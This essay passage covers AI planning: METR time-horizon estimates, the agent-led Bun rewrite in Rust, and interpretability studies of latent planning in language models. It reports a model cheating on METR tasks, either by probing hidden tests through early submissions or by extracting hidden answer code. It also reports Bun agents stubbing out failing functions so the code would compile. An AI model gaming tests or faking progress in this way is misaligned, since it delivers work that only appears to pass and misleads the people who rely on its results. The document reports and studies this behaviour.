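The estimate can also depend heavily on how METR treats cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

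| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The usual rule, which counts them as failures, makes most sense for someone who wants the work done, because a program that passes its tests by copying the answers may be useless. But it could underestimate what Sol can do, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Some of the failures may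 also be evidence of planning, because using an early submission to get information for a later one takes some foresight.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip them, so its figures often describe models that developers have already replaced.

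### If every minute carried the same risk

A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of its five-hour tasks, so an employer may want to know what it can do more reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which each minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's length:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

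Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 × h

On METR's old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures needed to make the same comparison for newer models on METR's current, larger set of tasks.

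| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant risk | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current | About 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, current | About 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, current | About 12 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

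In every row, METR's estimate is well below the prediction, so the models fail more of the shorter tasks than constant risk would imply. Length is therefore probably not the only reason they fail. A model may fail a half-hour task because it requires something the model can't do at all, yet complete a ten-hour task made up entirely of work it does well. Similarly, agents in the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

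The evidence against constant risk is still weak. On the current tasks, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that constant risk predicts. METR also estimates both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the curve's shape may account for part of the difference. The evidence is stronger that an employer who wants a model to succeed four times in five needs to give it much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

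### Eleven days of rewriting Bun

A single long job can show who did the planning, which a time horizon can't. In May 2026, a team of AI agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, directed the work using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

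Bun had more than 535,000 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

Sumner made the overall plan. He decided to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the structure of the old program so that his team would still understand the new one. He set the order of the stages, from writing a translation guide to fixing errors and running the tests. He tried the method on three files before using it on the rest. He had at least two other copies of Claude look for faults in each piece of work.

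The agents filled in much of the detail. After a three-hour conversation with Sumner, Claude wrote the guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then traced how each piece of data was used and proposed how long the program should keep it in memory. Other agents criticised the proposals, and the results went into a table for those who would write the code. Some parts of the program later turned out to depend on each other in circles, which Rust didn't allow between the separate units Sumner wanted. He had one group of agents work out and record where the code should go, and another group move it. These documents were plans in Bratman's sense, because they settled questions in advance and guided later work.

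The agents also needed correcting. About two minutes into the main translation, some of them ran commands that interfered with the others' files. When told to get the code to compile (turn it into a program the computer can run), some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors along with the functions' original code. Sumner noticed these problems and changed the instructions. In one place, an agent left a temporary value with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The plan failed because nothing ensured that anyone carried it out, and the new version could handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects.

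That was one of 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which the team later fixed. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. The programmer Simon Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun inside (Willison, 2026), which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version.

Bun was an unusually favourable case because the old program showed what the new one should do, and its tests made more than a million individual checks. One success also can't show how often such projects fail. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, gives a better idea. In it, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, sometimes over several weeks. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best model had scored 56% by July 2026. In both cases, the agents had an existing program to reproduce, so they didn't have to decide what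 was worth building. Sumner made that decision for Bun after considering stricter coding rules and a move to C++, another programming language.

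## Planning inside the model

The agents that translated Bun wrote their plans into files, where anyone could read them. A model might also plan without writing anything down. Researchers call this latent planning, and they look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

A model could plan ahead even though it produces one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and each produces 5,376 numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads can copy information from the activations at earlier positions in the text to later ones. So a model could choose a word early, store it in its activations and use it several tokens later.

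Rhyming couplets have become a standard test of planning. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and make sense in its own. A model can improvise, writing most of the second line before looking for a rhyme that fits, or plan, choosing a rhyme first and writing a line that leads to it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so readers can't tell from the text which one the model used.

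### Reading a future word with a probe

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on three families of open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine:

1. Claude wrote 1,200 varied couplets, and the researchers cut off the second lines.
2. The model under study wrote its own second lines, and the researchers saved its activations.
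3. For one layer and one position, such as the line break after the first line, they trained a probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line.
4. They tested the probe on the other 200.

The probe itself is a single formula:

probability of each word = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers set during training, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

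In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than probes at the first few tokens of the new line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. An attention head may have copied the sound of "fright" to the line break without any later computation depending on the copy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far ahead, even though counting in twos requires no plan.

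A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to identify the path the model had not chosen in a simple environment described in text. The probe scored 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored the alternatives, because a different probe might have found them.

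### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene. They change the activations and see what the model then writes. Ma and Rui used a method called activation patching:

1. The model reads a first line that ends in "fear", and the researchers save its activations at one position.
2. The model reads the same line with "fright" in place of "fear".
3. At one layer, the researchers replace the activations at that position with the saved ones.
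4. The model writes the second line, and they count how often it rhymes with "fear".

In one successful swap, the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, and the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear", although the first line still ended in "fright". Since the text hadn't changed, some later computation must have used the new activations. When the researchers instead used zeros, or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the new rhyme almost never appeared, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce it.

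Steering, another kind of intervention, adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations or subtracts one. Both methods show that the model can use information at a given position. They are weaker evidence that it normally does, because, as Ma and Rui acknowledge, the information might affect the output only when researchers insert it.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning requires a model's internal representation of a word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning. It must also shape the preceding words so that the planned word fits, which they call backward planning. A poet who chooses "night" and then leads up to it by writing about hoping for dawn is doing both.

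### A rabbit before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons are difficult to interpret because each tends to do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which ones contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

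They then tested these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit", and its earlier words also changed, from a comparison to a starving animal to "a powerful habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This worked only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features had also helped the model choose the word "like" earlier in the line, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

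The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a first line about a bot named Claude, for instance, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

This is strong evidence against Yann LeCun's claim that language models produce tokens without planning, at least for this model and some of its poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often the model plans. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or their copy of it may have lacked the right features. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present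 their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist. Outside researchers can't repeat the study because the model is proprietary.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. It replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The reply rhymes, but the researchers found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Until then, the relevant features represented sounds such as "et" and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". These seem to have combined at the end to produce "habit".

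The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma, eight tokens before it wrote the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the sorting rule and failed the task.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks, choosing only ones that Gemma could solve after instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They gave the other 36 neither label, so the results don't show how common planning is in Gemma's code. The base version of Gemma, which lacks instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks.

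The base model sometimes planned badly. In a task that required a mathematical formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right one.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Their steering method compares the average activations for first lines with two different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain":

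steering pattern = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added this pattern at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in a few that were already bad at rhyming. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma2 9B had described a brick house "enduring every trick", but after steering it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain".

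The researchers tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by removing the first line and the second line's final word, then having the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model should favor the original rhyme only if the rest of the second line suggests it. Every model produced words with that rhyme more often than chance would predict.

The researchers found a similar effect when the model answered questions. If a question called for "an eye" and they steered the model towards "heart", then even before reaching the noun it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Maar and colleagues concluded that latent planning is universal in these models, even those with only one billion parameters.

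The apparent conflict with the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvised its couplet may come from a difference in what the studies looked for. Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan to use a particular word, while Maar and colleagues looked for a rhyming sound. A model that prepares to end on an "-it" sound, without yet choosing between "rabbit" and "habit", would pass only Maar and colleagues' test. Nainani and colleagues also report only one couplet in detail.

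Ma and Rui's results seem to conflict even more sharply with Maar and colleagues' conclusion. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break in the best layer redirected the rhyme 63% of the time (confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was near zero at every layer, although probes could read the future rhyme there. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once.

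| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect. Size alone can't explain this, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. In Gemma, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Changing five attention heads reproduced most of the effect. The result comes from only five pairs of prompts, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with steering and much more data.

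The two studies' measurements largely agree. Both found that interventions at the first line's last word usually work. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui tested Gemma3 27B but not Gemma2 9B. The studies appear to conflict because the researchers were looking for different things. Maar and colleagues count it as planning if activations at either the last word or the line break influence both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui wanted to know which position the model relies on, and whether information about the rhyme moves to the line break and has its effect from there.

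An effect at the last word may not be planning. Changing the activations for "fright" may only make the model treat the line as if it ended in "fear". The model could then write most of the next line without a plan and refer back to that word when it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a process much like this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models began the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the first line's rhyme. The researchers could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

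In Maar and colleagues' missing-word test, the rest of the line favoured the rhyme, which is evidence that the models don't choose it entirely at the last moment. However, the two attention heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma2 9B mostly affected words near the end of the line. Some of these models may therefore prepare for a rhyme only a few words in advance.

### How far ahead models look

The simplest plans reach one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" in order to choose "an" over "a". Of the five models whose internal features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing features related to "accountant" made such choices less accurate. Strengthening these features helped models with four and eight billion parameters,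 so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found signs that such foresight becomes more stable as a model writes. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B make 60 consecutive guesses at the heights of random British adults, and used the activations at each comma to predict later guesses. Predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead, but predictions of the third guess ahead, eight tokens away, improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

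The researchers suggest that a model is less certain how to continue a person's text than its own, so its early plans shift and later ones settle. Alternatively, the lists may have become repetitive because the models always chose the most likely token. The later guesses would then be easy to predict without a plan, as with the model that counts in twos. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the model used the information in them.

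Other probes find little foresight when a model has to reason through several steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained specifically for the study's 12 tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list, writing out the count as it went. Until the smaller model counted the last digit, a probe could predict its final answer only about half the time, no better than chance. After that, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. The written count therefore seems to have produced the answer rather than repeating one the model already had. On easier questions, early activations did contain a rough signal of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching.

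Stories test planning over a longer span. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, with about 12 main events in each. Probes of the models' activations could predict what kind of change an event would bring, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead. But their advantage over programs that read only the story so far was clear only for the next event. The activations may therefore contain little about later events that an attentive reader couldn't guess.

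Steering one of these models, OLMo-3.1-32B, changed the share of events that involved relationships, but made the stories somewhat worse. A similar attempt with a Gemma model failed, even though the probe could predict the model's next event well. Jung and colleagues applied the steering at every token, so the OLMo result doesn't show that the model had formed a plan early in the story and followed it later.

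### From a couplet to a project

None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models generally showed more signs of planning, so frontier models may plan further ahead, but results from small models don't show how far. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest, without testing the idea, that reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model for the results of its own output, may encourage more planning than learning to predict existing text does.

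A model that can plan a rhyme may not be able to plan a project. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" and to complete a couplet, and Maar and colleagues found that different attention heads are active when models rhyme and when they answer questions. These abilities seem to develop separately, perhaps because each helps with a common type of text.

The clearest latent plans researchers have found concern a single word or rhyme and last no more than a line. A lawyer planning a case has to think much further ahead, but an agent that keeps its larger plan in a file may need latent planning only for the next few words.

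To test whether a latent plan guides an agent's work, researchers could identify the agent's internal representation of a project's goal and suppress it early in the job. If the agent still wrote fluently but requested different documents or did the steps in a different order, that would be evidence of such a plan.
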